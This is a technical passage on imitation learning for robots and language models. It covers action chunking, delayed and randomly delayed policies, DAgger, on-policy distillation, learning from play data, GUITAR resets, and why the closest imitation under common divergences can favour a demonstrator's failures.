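Diffusion policies trained on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, predicted 20 actions from each image. The human's action was easiest to predict from an image ten steps old, which is half a second at the demonstrations' rate of 20 steps a second. Every delay of up to 17 steps gave a better prediction than the current image did.

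A learned policy probably fails to imitate a human demonstrator partly because of how people move. Lazzati and colleagues cite evidence that people update visually guided movements only 2 to 10 times a second. They also found that demonstrators pause at turning points, for example after reaching a drawer handle and before pulling it. Suppose a demonstrator waits for ten steps and pulls on the eleventh, while the image stays the same. A policy that sees only the current image learns to pull with a probability of 1/11 at each step, so it has a 25 per cent chance of pulling within three steps, perhaps before the grip is secure. An image from before the pause shows when the arm arrived, and so when the pause should end.

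The team then tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step, as ordinary policies do, but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, the ordinary version succeeded in 68.9 per cent of rollouts, the chunked version in 89.2 per cent and the delayed version in 94.0 per cent. The delayed version does not commit to a sequence of actions or make fewer decisions, so neither is necessary for success on these tasks. Learning better features did not explain the gain either. Training on chunks helped a policy that acted on the current image, but was not meaningfully better than training a delayed policy directly.

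Human pauses and delays don't explain the whole gain. Across the 90 tasks, the advantage of chunking had little correlation with how much an older image improved prediction. Lazzati and colleagues argue that the rest comes from less compounding error, since an older observation dates from a time when the robot had drifted less. In their worst case, the error of a policy that uses the current state grows as $2^H$. For a policy that executes chunks of $k$ actions, or acts with a delay of $k$ steps, it grows at most as

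$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

provided the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions well that far ahead. With 100 steps and $k=10$, this is about $3\times10^{10}$ instead of $10^{30}$. Neither number is any use as a guarantee, but the theory gives chunks and delays the same advantage. For arms that move directly to a commanded position, the paper gives much milder rates, of $H^2$ for the current state and $H^2/k$ for chunks or delays.

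A fixed delay was not enough on four harder tasks from robomimic, so the team tried a random delay. At each step, the robot executes an action chosen at random from those the policy has recently predicted for that step. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the tasks.

| Tasks | Current image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
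| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Moving a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Moving an object with two arms | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Using random delays worked nearly as well as chunking on every task, and sometimes better. The same was true on a real robot arm, which put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster, and put a piece of toy or real sushi in a cup. Each method was tested on each of these tasks with 50 rollouts. On the real arm, using a fixed delay worked better than using the current image, but not always as well as chunking.

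Lazzati and colleagues explain this by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are better than a typical member's. During training, the network learns to predict the same action from many earlier images. Chunking uses all these predictions in turn and a random delay mixes them, but a fixed delay uses only one.

The idea that chunking works because it resembles an ensemble is less certain than the success rates. Ensembles often work by averaging, and averaging the predictions lowered the error on withheld demonstrations. But on the tool-hanging task, the averaged policy succeeded in only 42.2 per cent of rollouts, fewer than the policy with one fixed delay. The team concludes that the random choice matters, but the usual account of ensembles does not predict that. Combining several separately trained policies raised success with chunking from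 75.2 to 87.6 per cent on tool-hanging and from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent on the two-arm task. This shows that ensembles help, but not that their resemblance to chunking explains why chunking works.

These results are consistent with the earlier accounts but narrow them. Zhang and colleagues proved that executing chunks is sufficient to prevent exponential growth on stable machines, but the experiments show that it is often unnecessary in practice. According to both papers, predicting a chunk and executing only its first action is not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem assumes that the action depends only on the current situation, which is not true of a delayed policy.

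The finding is limited to control rates of about 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies did not match chunking until the team grouped the actions into blocks of five. At that speed, a person's commands change more slowly than the computer records them, so keeping neighbouring actions consistent does matter. A policy that acts on an image half a second old will also respond late if someone moves the object, a problem that doesn't show up in tasks where only the robot moves.

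### When the world has changed

Chunks, delays and corrections deal with situations that the policy causes, but they don't prepare it for a new kitchen, different lighting or a camera knocked out of place.

In *ScaleVLA*, changing the objects or scenes cut the success rate from over 90 per cent to between 23 and 45 per cent. Other policies did worse at new heights or with swapped camera positions, but those tests broke a known shortcut, so they do not show how far an average policy's success rate would fall.

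A developer can test which kind of shift is responsible by having the demonstrator record a few runs in the new setting and measuring the policy's prediction error on them. The demonstrator controls these runs, so they contain none of the policy's own mistakes. If the error is much higher than on withheld demonstrations from the old setting, the change in the world is at least part of the problem. If it is about the same but rollouts still fail, compounding error is more likely. Comparing one policy across two settings avoids some of the trouble with using prediction error to rank different policies, but it can still miss a small error at a critical moment.

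When the setting differs from the one in the demonstrations, the developer needs recordings from the new setting, or from enough different settings to cover it. DAgger can collect them if the policy runs in the new setting, but a policy that fails immediately will spend its rollouts in useless situations. Ordinary demonstrations take less effort to start with, and corrections become useful once the policy can complete part of the task. Chunking may hurt if the world changes during a rollout, because the robot finishes its current sequence of actions before responding.

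### The same remedy for language models

In ordinary training, a language model continues text by human writers or a stronger model, but in use the text so far includes the model's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested a small version of this problem in handwriting recognition. Their program read words one character at a time, using its guess at the previous character to help read the next. Reading each character separately gave an accuracy of 82 per cent. Training with the true previous character gave 83.6 per cent, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, gave 85.5 per cent. The gain was small, but the program's guess was only a small part of its input.

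**On-policy distillation** applies the same idea to large language models. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new answers. As with the demonstrator in DAgger, the teacher labels situations that the student reached. Its labels are much cheaper than a human's, and each one is a probability distribution instead of a single action. Unlike DAgger, the method usually trains on new answers without keeping all the old ones.

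The conditions for DAgger's guarantee suggest that this will work only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, which it may not be able to do. In the self-distillation experiment, even the version that saw the reference solution failed to recover from 23 per cent of the partial answers that had gone wrong, so its labels on those answers are poor guides to recovery.

The student also has to be able to predict the teacher's labels from what it can see. In the example from *PAST*, any row of identical binary digits was a correct answer, but the teacher always repeated a digit that was hidden from the student. Suppose the student has learned from the teacher's own answers to repeat whatever digit it writes first. If it writes a row of ones when the hidden digit is zero, the teacher labels every position zero. This kind of mismatch occurs in half of the student's answers, so its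 best prediction at each position is an even chance of either digit. On-policy distillation would therefore train the student to stop repeating its first digit, even though doing so always gave a correct answer.

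## Learning from play data

DAgger collects examples of recovery by letting an unfinished policy make mistakes. Play data, which is recorded without a set task, also contains recoveries, because people sometimes drop or miss objects and try again. A developer would cut most of those moments from a demonstration. However, play recordings may never include the sequence of actions the robot will later need.

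### Who plays, and with what body

In teleoperated play, a person controls the robot's body and follows their own curiosity. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded seven hours of this play with a simulated arm at a desk that had a sliding door, a drawer, three buttons and a block. The robot can perform every recorded action because the person acted through its body, and few of the actions are pointless because people who see a button tend to press it. But people also have favourite objects, and the method assumes that the operator does not play with one object and ignore the others. Lynch and colleagues expect this assumption to be brittle for a robot that learns over a long period.

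A robot can also play by itself. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model look at the scene and propose instructions, such as pushing an object forward, which a pretrained robot policy then attempted. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision. They varied the wording of the instructions because unfamiliar wording makes the policy behave in more varied ways. This kind of play takes little human time, but it depends on what the policy can already do. Most of the recordings were very similar, with few unusual interactions.

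Play data can be collected without a robot by filming people. *MimicDroid* (2025) used an hour of video of a person handling objects with one hand. The video contains no robot commands, so software estimates the wrist's position in each frame. The action for each frame is then the wrist's position in the next frame, together with whether the hand is open or closed. These estimates leave out force, and the robot's arm may be unable to follow the path of a human wrist.

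### Latent plans

Lynch and colleagues' method turns unlabelled play into training examples in five steps:

1. Take random windows of 32 steps from the recording. At 30 steps a second, each lasts about one second.
2. Treat the last observation in the window as the goal. The window then shows one way to get from its first observation to that goal, so nobody has to label it.
3. Train a network to read the whole window and encode it as a latent plan $z$, a list of numbers that can represent how the operator reached the goal.
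4. Train a second network to predict the plan from the first and last observations alone.
5. Train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions from the current observation, the goal and the plan.

All three networks train together on the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{32}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g, z) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{window})\,\|\,p(z \mid s_1, s_g)\big)$$

where $s_1$ is the first observation and $s_g$ is the goal. The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning with two extra inputs. The second trains the network $p$, which sees only the start and the goal, to give high probability to the plans that the network $q$ finds in the whole window. The plan is there because an operator can put a ball in a cup by placing it, tossing it or bouncing it, and a policy that knows only the start and the goal might average these. Lynch and colleagues kept $\beta$ below 1, which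 was enough to prevent the plan from collapsing.

When the robot acts, the user supplies a goal, such as an image of the open drawer. No recorded window exists, so the plan comes from $p$. The policy follows it for 32 steps and then receives a new one.

They tested this on 18 tasks at the same desk, including opening the drawer, pressing each button and putting the block on a shelf. They also recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, about an hour and a half in total, and trained a separate cloned policy for each. The single play policy succeeded in 85.5 per cent of attempts and the 18 cloned policies in 70.3 per cent. A play policy trained on only 30 minutes of play still succeeded in 71.8 per cent. All of these policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, and the play policies were trained on at most three hours of play.

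The variety of the recordings probably explains much of the result. Ninety minutes of play covered 4.2 times as many combinations of object positions as 90 minutes of demonstrations. The play policies were also more robust when the arm started up to 40 centimetres from its usual position, and one of them closed the sliding door on its third attempt. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because both sets of policies used recurrent networks that predate ACT and Diffusion Policy. It also doesn't show how the policies would perform in other rooms, since the robot was tested where the operator had played.

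A window of a second or two rarely contains a whole interaction with an object. *PLATO* (2022) therefore divided play data into interactions of varying length, so that one plan could cover a longer stretch.

### Using play to predict instead of to copy

Newer systems often use play to train a **world model**, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after a given series of actions. He, Dou and colleagues (2026) did this in *PlayPolicy* for a robot hand that must turn a cube to a requested orientation. They cloned a policy from about 15 minutes of human play, let it play by itself for hours, and trained a world model on the resulting data. To reach a goal, the computer draws 1,024 short action sequences from the play policy, predicts where each would lead, and executes the first part of the best one. It then observes the cube and plans again.

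They compared this planner with relabelled cloning, which follows Lynch and colleagues in treating outcomes in the recordings as goals. Both methods used the same 701,000 recorded steps. The table shows in how many of 128 simulated trials each method brought the cube close enough to its goal.

| Method | Within 23 degrees | Within 34 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Play policy with no goal | 15.6% | 36.7% |
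| Relabelled cloning | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| Policy cloned from the planner's choices | 40.6% | 72.7% |
| Planner | 72.7% | 91.4% |

As the first row shows, a hand that turns the cube aimlessly will pass within 34 degrees of the goal in more than a third of trials. Relabelled cloning beat that by only 17 percentage points. He and colleagues conclude that the play contained useful motions but that relabelling alone could not reliably combine them. On a real hand, the planner came within 34 degrees of the goal in 90.0 per cent of trials. They did not test relabelled cloning on the real hand, and they call their hardware results provisional.

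The planner does not need a very accurate world model, because it replans from a fresh observation. After five hours of real play, the model's average error over 50 steps was 28.4 degrees, compared with 38.6 degrees for guessing that the cube does not move.

The type of play policy affected the data more than its prediction error would suggest. A deterministic policy and a diffusion policy had similar errors on withheld recordings (0.192 and 0.181), but the diffusion policy covered 84 per cent of the transitions between orientations on He and colleagues' measure, and the deterministic policy covered 55 per cent. The deterministic policy reached most of the same orientations through a narrower set of motions, which is what mode averaging would produce.

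Play data is especially useful for learning to predict failures. Yin and colleagues trained a video world model separately on six hours each of demonstrations, human play and robot play, then measured how far its predicted images were from the real ones. For missed grasps, the error was 0.080 after training on demonstrations, 0.071 on human play and 0.066 on robot play. For successful actions, the errors were nearly equal (0.084, 0.086 and 0.082). This is the expected pattern if demonstrations contain many successes but few misses.

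### The sequence that play never contains

As Shah described, a robot can learn what its movements do from data that includes nothing like the human's skilled behaviour. The mild and severe versions of this problem need different fixes.

Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, pick up a block, put it in the drawer, close the drawer and press a button that turns on a light. In the play data, the operator chooses at random among ten actions of three seconds each (ignoring that some are possible only after others). Seven hours of play contain 8,400 actions. Each action appears about 840 times and each pair of successive actions about 84 times, so windows of three seconds cover every part of the task. But the chance that a given run of five actions matches the task is 1 in 100,000. The full sequence would appear about once in 83 hours of play, and there is only an 8 per cent chance that it appears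 in these seven.

Now the user gives the policy an image of the finished task, with the drawer closed, as it already is, and the block out of sight. No training window began with the block on the desk and ended with it inside a closed drawer. The policy was therefore never trained on an example where the first step towards such a goal was to open the drawer, and it may press the button instead.

A planner could in principle find the sequence, since the world model was trained on the effects of every action. But if it draws 1,024 random sequences of five actions, it has only a 1 per cent chance of including the right one. It also has to look five actions ahead, because opening the drawer makes the scene look less like the goal. It is more practical to give the policy intermediate goals, starting with the open drawer. One demonstration of the whole task provides these goals in the right order,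 and the policy can learn the many ways of reaching each one from play.

In the severe version, the play data lacks part of the task. Suppose the robot has to open a bottle with a child-resistant cap, which comes off only if someone presses and turns it at the same time. During play, the operator often pressed the cap and often turned it, but never did both at once. A model trained on these recordings can correctly predict that pressing lowers the cap slightly and that turning makes it click. Nothing in the data distinguishes the cap from one that never comes off. An open bottle never appears as a goal, and a planner may reject the right action because the model predicts that the cap will stay on. A single demonstration would show that the cap comes off and how to remove it.

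A developer can find out which version applies by giving the policy each intermediate goal in turn. If the policy reaches all of them, it lacks only the order. If it always fails at one, the developer can search the recordings for windows that end in that state. If there are none, the play does not contain the skill. If there are many, the cause is something else, perhaps the robot's sensing or the policy's training.

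*Tether* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses the mild version of the problem in a robot that practises by itself. The robot can move an object from the shelf to the table only if the object is on the shelf, which may rarely happen in undirected play, so a vision-language model plans a series of tasks that leads to one with few successes so far. Starting from ten demonstrations of each task, the robot recorded over 1,000 successes in 26 hours, with about a minute of human help. Policies trained on these recordings were competitive with policies trained on human demonstrations. Strictly speaking, this is practice rather than play, because every attempt has a set task. The robot also needs someone to demonstrate each task first, so it would not discover how to open the bottle.

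### Using play as a place to start practising

In the bottle example, the robot can do what the human does, but that behaviour is missing from the data. When the robot cannot do what the human does, play data can instead help by showing situations that the robot can reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use such data to speed up the learner's practice in inverse reinforcement learning.

Practice can take a very long time if it always begins at the start of the task. Suppose a task consists of 20 decisions with two options each, and only one sequence earns a reward. A learner acting at random would need about a million tries on average to find it. But if the developer can place the learner just before the last decision of a successful run, it needs to try only two actions. The starting point can then move back one decision at a time, and since the learner already knows how to finish from the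 next decision, it can learn the whole task in 40 tries. Placing the learner in a chosen situation is called a **reset**.

Earlier methods reset the learner to situations from the demonstrations. This wastes practice if the learner cannot reach them, as with the humanoid that cannot jump high enough to dunk. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm, GUITAR, can also reset it to situations from other data, such as play or clumsy demonstrations recorded with a body like the learner's. It repeats two steps:

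1. It compares the demonstrations with the learner's rollouts and changes the reward slightly, so that the demonstrations score higher.
2. It resets the learner to situations from the mixed data and improves the policy under that reward. It works backwards from the last decision, so that the learner already knows what it will do afterwards.

At the end, the learner keeps the policy with the lowest validation error. The other data only provide starting points. They do not affect the reward, and the learner does not copy the actions in them, so it does not pick up clumsiness from clumsy play.

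### What the bound requires of the data

If the policy search in the second step is perfect, the shortfall is at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi \min\left\{1+\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_E}},\; C_B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{k}{N_E+N_B}}\right)\right\} + H\sqrt{\frac{k'}{N_E}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{m}}$$

Here $N_E$ is the number of recorded situations from the demonstrator, $N_B$ is the number from the other data, and $m$ is the number of rounds. Both $k$ and $k'$ grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and $k$ also grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

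The first term is the misspecification error. As before, $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures the improvement the policy class misses, but now over the mixture of situations used for resets. This term grows linearly with $H$, so the errors don't compound quadratically. The second term comes from estimating the demonstrator's behaviour from a limited sample. Play data cannot reduce it, because it depends only on $N_E$. The third term is the same as in the simpler bound given earlier, as is the $H^2\epsilon$ that an imperfect policy search would add.

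The coefficient $C_B$ measures how well the play data cover the situations a target policy visits. It is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often that situation occurs in the play data. If the policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a doorway and 2 per cent of the play takes place there, $C_B$ is at least 5. If none of the play takes place there, $C_B$ is infinite.

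The full theorem uses the demonstrator as the target, but data from the learner's body cannot cover situations that only the demonstrator can reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore restate the condition with the best policy in the learner's class as the target, though they only sketch the proof. This version adds an error for the difference between that policy and the demonstrator, which data from the learner's body cannot reduce.

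The other data improve the bound only if the second option in the braces is smaller than the first, which requires

$$C_B < \frac{1+\sqrt{k/N_E}}{1+\sqrt{k/(N_E+N_B)}}$$

With a million policies, a thousand rewards and a 5 per cent chance of failure, $k$ is about 24. With 100 situations from the demonstrator and 10,000 from play, $C_B$ has to be below 1.42, so every situation would have to be at least 70 per cent as common in the play as in the target policy's rollouts. Ordinary play is unlikely to meet this condition. If the best policy divides its time evenly among 10 regions, and the play divides its time evenly among 100 that include them, $C_B$ is 10. The play may still help in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But in theory, play that stays near the task is better than play that covers as much as possible.

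### The maze experiments

The main experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a small maze. In one, the demonstrator took the upper corridor, but a barrier blocked it for the learner, which had to take the lower one. Besides the demonstrations, there was a second dataset from a policy trained in the learner's own maze. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with two cloned policies, one trained on the demonstrations and one on both datasets. They also compared it with inverse reinforcement learning that reset the learner either to the start or to situations from the demonstrations. Among the methods that let the learner practise, only GUITAR solved the maze. The cloned policies did poorly.

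In a second maze, a limit of 50 steps kept the learner from reaching the second half of the demonstrator's route, and the other data covered only the first half. GUITAR learned faster than the method that reset to all the demonstrator's situations, but its advantage was smaller than in the blocked maze. Another experiment changed the joint ranges and limb sizes of a simulated humanoid and a four-legged robot. The learner could not take up the demonstrator's poses without deforming its body, so it could not be reset to them. Resetting it to situations from a policy with the same body as the learner made learning faster than always starting at the beginning.

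These experiments support the claim about where to practise, but they do not test human play. The other data in the blocked maze came from a policy that already solved it, and a developer with such a policy would not need GUITAR. The comparison also omitted a policy cloned from those data alone. The reward in that maze depended only on the robot's horizontal position, because its route had to differ from the demonstrator's. The researchers thus told the learner which differences didn't matter, but a developer facing a new task may not know which differences to ignore.

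Wider coverage does not always help. In a larger maze without added misspecification, resets to short recordings worked as well as resets to the full dataset, while resets to long recordings failed. The short recordings were more concentrated near the goals.

Resets are also much easier in simulation, because nobody can place a real robot in mid-stride. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead ran a cloned policy for a random number of steps and started practice from the state it reached. In simulated tests, this helped when the cloned policy was good but had no visible benefit for a humanoid, whose cloned policy was poor.

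### When to collect play, demonstrations or both

For one or a few tasks, demonstrations are usually the better choice. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments, cloning from about five minutes of demonstrations per task gave about the same average success as training on 30 minutes of play. By that measure, play saves recording time only when the robot has more than about six tasks to learn. The threshold could be lower, because the five minutes don't include time spent resetting the scene between demonstrations. It could be much higher for tasks that take longer than a second or two.

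Play data is a good choice when the robot has to do many short tasks with the same objects, or when the developer wants a world model that predicts failures. A robot that can already move objects without breaking them can record most of this data itself, starting from a short session of human play. Video is even easier to collect, but it suits tasks where force matters little, and it requires a reliable way to turn hand positions into robot commands.

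Long or skilled tasks call for both demonstrations and play data. The developer can start with a few demonstrations of the whole task, check which parts the play data lacks, and record more demonstrations of those parts. Both are also useful when the robot cannot follow the human's path. The demonstrations then show what to achieve, and play data recorded through the robot's own body shows where it can practise, if it has a simulator or another way to reset.

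## Why the closest imitation can be the worst behaviour

Some of the gap usually remains after the repairs, so every policy that training can produce differs from the demonstrator. The policy that differs least can be useless, as in an example from Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry*.

A human stacks blocks successfully in 95 per cent of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does. The user would like the robot to stack slowly every time, which the human never does.

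### What each measure prefers

The human stacks quickly with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. The robot stacks slowly with probability $1-f$ and fails with probability $f$, so failure is the only outcome they share. The table compares a robot that never fails, one that fails as often as the human, and one that always fails.

| Measure | $f=0$ | $f=0.05$ | $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
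| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| KL divergence, robot first | infinite | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL divergence, human first | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| The same, with a floor of 0.001 on fast success | infinite | 6.51 | 6.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.593 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The chance that the robot matches the human is $0.05f$, which is highest when the robot always fails ($f=1$). The KL divergence with the robot's distribution first is infinite if the robot ever does something the human never does. Only $f=1$ avoids this, and the divergence is then $\ln 20$, or about 3.0.

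With the human first, as in log loss, the divergence is infinite for every $f$, because the human often does something the robot never does. In practice, a network gives every option some small probability. If it always gives fast success 0.001, the divergence is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.001} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{f}$$

The first term is fixed and the second falls as $f$ rises, so moving all the remaining probability to failure gives the lowest value. That value is only 0.15 lower than at $f=0.05$.

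For both orders, the closest policy takes the human's distribution, removes whatever the robot cannot do, and scales up the probability of what is left, which here is only failure.

Christiano also claims that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human. Whether it does depends on how the discriminator is scored. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that an ideal discriminator trained with log loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant. (The paper omits a factor of one half, so its values would be twice those in the table.) This divergence falls steadily as $f$ rises, as Christiano says. But if the discriminator only has to guess "human" or "robot", and sees equal numbers of each, its best accuracy is 97.5 per cent for every $f$ from 0.05 to 1, because the total variation is the same throughout that range.

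The tie is awkward because total variation measures the largest possible shortfall under any reward between 0 and 1. The worst case for both robots is a reward of 1 for fast stacking and 0 for everything else, which gives the human 0.95 and both robots nothing. A guarantee that covers every such reward is therefore no better for a robot that stacks slowly in 95 per cent of trials than for one that never stacks.

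### How training arrives at failure

In adversarial imitation, where the policy earns reward for looking human, an ideal discriminator gives a slow success no chance of being human. It gives a failure a chance of

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+f}$$

At $f=0.05$ this probability is one half, so the robot earns more by failing and begins to fail more often. The reward for failing shrinks as failures become more frequent, but it stays above zero because even at $f=1$ a failure has a 4.8 per cent chance of having come from the human.

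Christiano describes a similar problem in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. A human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to look human then chases stars it can't get and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Unlike the block-stacking robot, which copies the human's failure, this learner fails because it attempts something only the human can do.

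Researchers often recommend the robot-first KL divergence, which they call the reverse KL, for safety. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) says that the human-first order can lead to potentially dangerous averages of the demonstrator's behaviour, while the robot-first order leads the policy to put little probability where there are no demonstrations. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) adds that the robot-first order compares the policy with the demonstrator in situations the policy itself reaches, which helps with distribution shift. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* argues that learning one of the demonstrator's modes is often enough for the task.

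These arguments work for the robot that can pass a post on either side, because both of the demonstrator's modes are good and the robot can reach them. In the block-stacking task, the robot can reach only the bad mode. Avoiding behaviour that no demonstration shows keeps the first robot from hitting the post, but it also keeps the second from stacking slowly.

The example also weakens the main safety argument for copying humans, which is that a copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", in Christiano's words. The robot that always fails meets this condition, although the useful robot does not. The condition limits what a policy does but not how often it does it. In the example, the result is a harmless fallen pile of blocks, but a robot that copied only a nurse's rare medication errors would also meet the condition.

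### The Wasserstein reply

One participant in the 2019 exchange thought that the Wasserstein distance would avoid this result. It requires a distance between outcomes. Let slow success lie at a distance $d_{\text{slow}}$ from fast success, and failure at $d_{\text{fail}}$. For $f$ of at least 0.05, the distance between robot and human is

$$W = d_{\text{slow}}(1-f) + d_{\text{fail}}(f-0.05)$$

If failure is farther from fast success than slow success is, $W$ is lowest at $f=0.05$. Otherwise, always failing gives a $W$ at least as low. The table shows one distance of each kind. In the first row, slow success is at distance 1 from fast success, and failure is at distance 10 from both. In the second, the distance is the difference in duration, and failures take 2 seconds.

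| Distance between outcomes | $f=0$ | $f=0.05$ | $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure far from success | 1.45 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| Difference in duration | 7.05 | 6.65 | 0.95 |

The reply therefore works if the developer has already defined the distance so that a fallen pile counts as worse than a slowly built one. This is easy for block stacking, because the distance only has to rank the outcomes correctly, not give them exact values. Even then, the measure ranks a robot that drops the blocks in 5 per cent of trials above one that never drops them.

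Developers do train policies this way. Google Research's *Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime* describes PWIL, a method that reduces the Wasserstein distance between the agent's situations and actions and those of the expert. It also proposes using this distance to compare an agent with an expert when the true reward is unknown. Going by the second row of the table, that comparison would give the top rank to the robot that always fails.

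When the bodies differ, it may be hard to define a distance between the human's situations and the robot's. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2022) avoids this problem by using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between one agent's situations with the distances between the other's. With the three outcomes here, this method can confuse success with failure. If success and failure are 10 apart for both the human and the robot, a robot that fails 5 per cent of the time and one that fails 95 per cent of the time both match the human perfectly. Such an exact confusion is unlikely in practice, because real recordings have far more structure than two outcomes.

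The participant conceded that there may be no good way to measure the distance between two texts. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams adds one character, while a harmless paraphrase may change every word.

Another option is to compare only the features that matter. If the measure records whether the pile is standing and ignores time, the robot with $f=0.05$ matches the human exactly. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* proposes scoring rules of this kind but calls their safety unclear, because the system may act dangerously in the ways it does not copy the human. A robot scored only on whether the pile is standing could swing its arm into someone's hand.

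### Removing what the robot cannot copy

A developer might instead change the demonstrations, most simply by deleting the failures, as many robotics teams do. But the human and the robot then have no outcome in common. The chance of a match is zero for every $f$, both KL divergences are infinite, and the other two measures in the first table are at their maximum. Training no longer favours failure, but it doesn't favour slow stacking either.

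Some methods give less weight to demonstrations that the robot cannot reproduce. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) weights each demonstration as a whole by a feasibility score. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) estimates feasibility from the robot's own practice. It trains a network to reconstruct the movements the robot has made so far, and gives little weight to demonstrated movements that the network reconstructs badly.

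One of their simulated tests closely resembles Christiano's example. A point had to travel 8 metres, and exceeding its speed limit ended the trial. Half of the 20 demonstrations exceeded that limit. Ordinary adversarial imitation succeeded in 15 per cent of trials and the weighted version in 90 per cent. The spread of the results suggests that nearly every trained policy either always succeeded or never did, so the comparison is roughly 3 of 20 training runs against 18 of 20. This is good evidence that demonstrations the learner cannot match can make adversarial imitation fail. It does not show a learner choosing the human's failures, because all the demonstrations reached the goal.

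The weighting worked because the other half of the demonstrations were slow successes. In the block-stacking task, the same weighting would discard the fast successes and keep the failures, so a robot that always failed would imitate the remaining data perfectly.

The human can also change what they do. If a share $s$ of the trials are slow successes, failures stay at 5 per cent and the rest are fast, both KL divergences (the human-first one with its floor) are lowest at about

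$$f = \frac{0.05}{0.05+s}$$

The robot that imitates most closely still fails 83 per cent of the time with one slow success in 100 trials, while with 45 in 100 it fails 10 per cent of the time.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) describes a method that helps people make this change. Demonstrators hold a gripper that vibrates when they exceed the robot's limits, and afterwards they see which parts of the movement the robot could not follow. In tests with 15 people and two tasks, the full method performed more than 3.2 times as well as learning without the feedback. Teleoperation goes further, because someone who drives the slow arm also stacks slowly, so Christiano's example no longer applies.

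### Whole rollouts and single steps

The calculations so far compare whole outcomes, whereas behaviour cloning compares one action at a time and usually gives a different answer. Suppose the human moves the arm at 33 centimetres a second and the robot can manage only 10. The available command with the lowest squared error is then 10. Dropping the block would not reduce that error, so the loss does not favour it.

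The cloned robot learns to let go of the block early about as often as the human does. If the human's drops are spread evenly over the 3 seconds and the robot copies the rate per second, it fails in about 16 per cent of its 10-second attempts, which is more often than the human but far from always. Distribution shift may add other failures. For example, a robot that executes a long chunk of actions may open its gripper when the human would, before its slower arm has arrived.

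Cloning can still produce Christiano's result if a single decision determines the outcome. Suppose the options are "lift fast", "lift slowly" and "let go", and the policy can't give "lift fast" more than a tiny probability. Log loss then moves the remaining probability to "let go". This requires a loss that treats the options as unrelated labels and a policy class that excludes the human's usual choice. A network that can output "lift fast" will do so, and the arm will move as fast as it can.

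Methods that match whole rollouts are more exposed, even when the learner can almost copy the success. Consider a language model that answers 95 per cent of questions with a long proof and gives up on the rest. A smaller student can give up in exactly the same way, but the best proof it can write differs from the teacher's by a total KL divergence of $K$, student first, added up over all the tokens. The closest student overall gives up with probability

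$$f = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-K}}$$

| Mismatch over the whole proof, $K$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the closest student gives up | 5% | 13% | 51% | 89% | 99.9% |

Giving up is short and easy to copy, so it avoids nearly all of the mismatch that builds up over a proof. If the proof is 1,000 tokens long, an average mismatch of 0.005 per token is enough to make the student give up 89 per cent of the time. Ordinary cloning scores the opening words separately, so a student trained that way would begin a proof 95 per cent of the time, though it might not finish it correctly. Under on-policy distillation, the student's opening words stay close to the teacher's if training adjusts each token only for the mismatch at that token. If training also counts the later mismatch that follows from a choice, the student learns to give up.

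This is the opposite of the tray example, where comparing whole batches selected the better policy and log loss selected one that scattered the parts. The squared Hellinger distance, which Rohatgi and colleagues use for such comparisons, is 1.90 for the robot with $f=0.05$ and 1.55 for the one that always fails. The robot that always fails is therefore the nearest policy in the class, which is the benchmark in their bounds.

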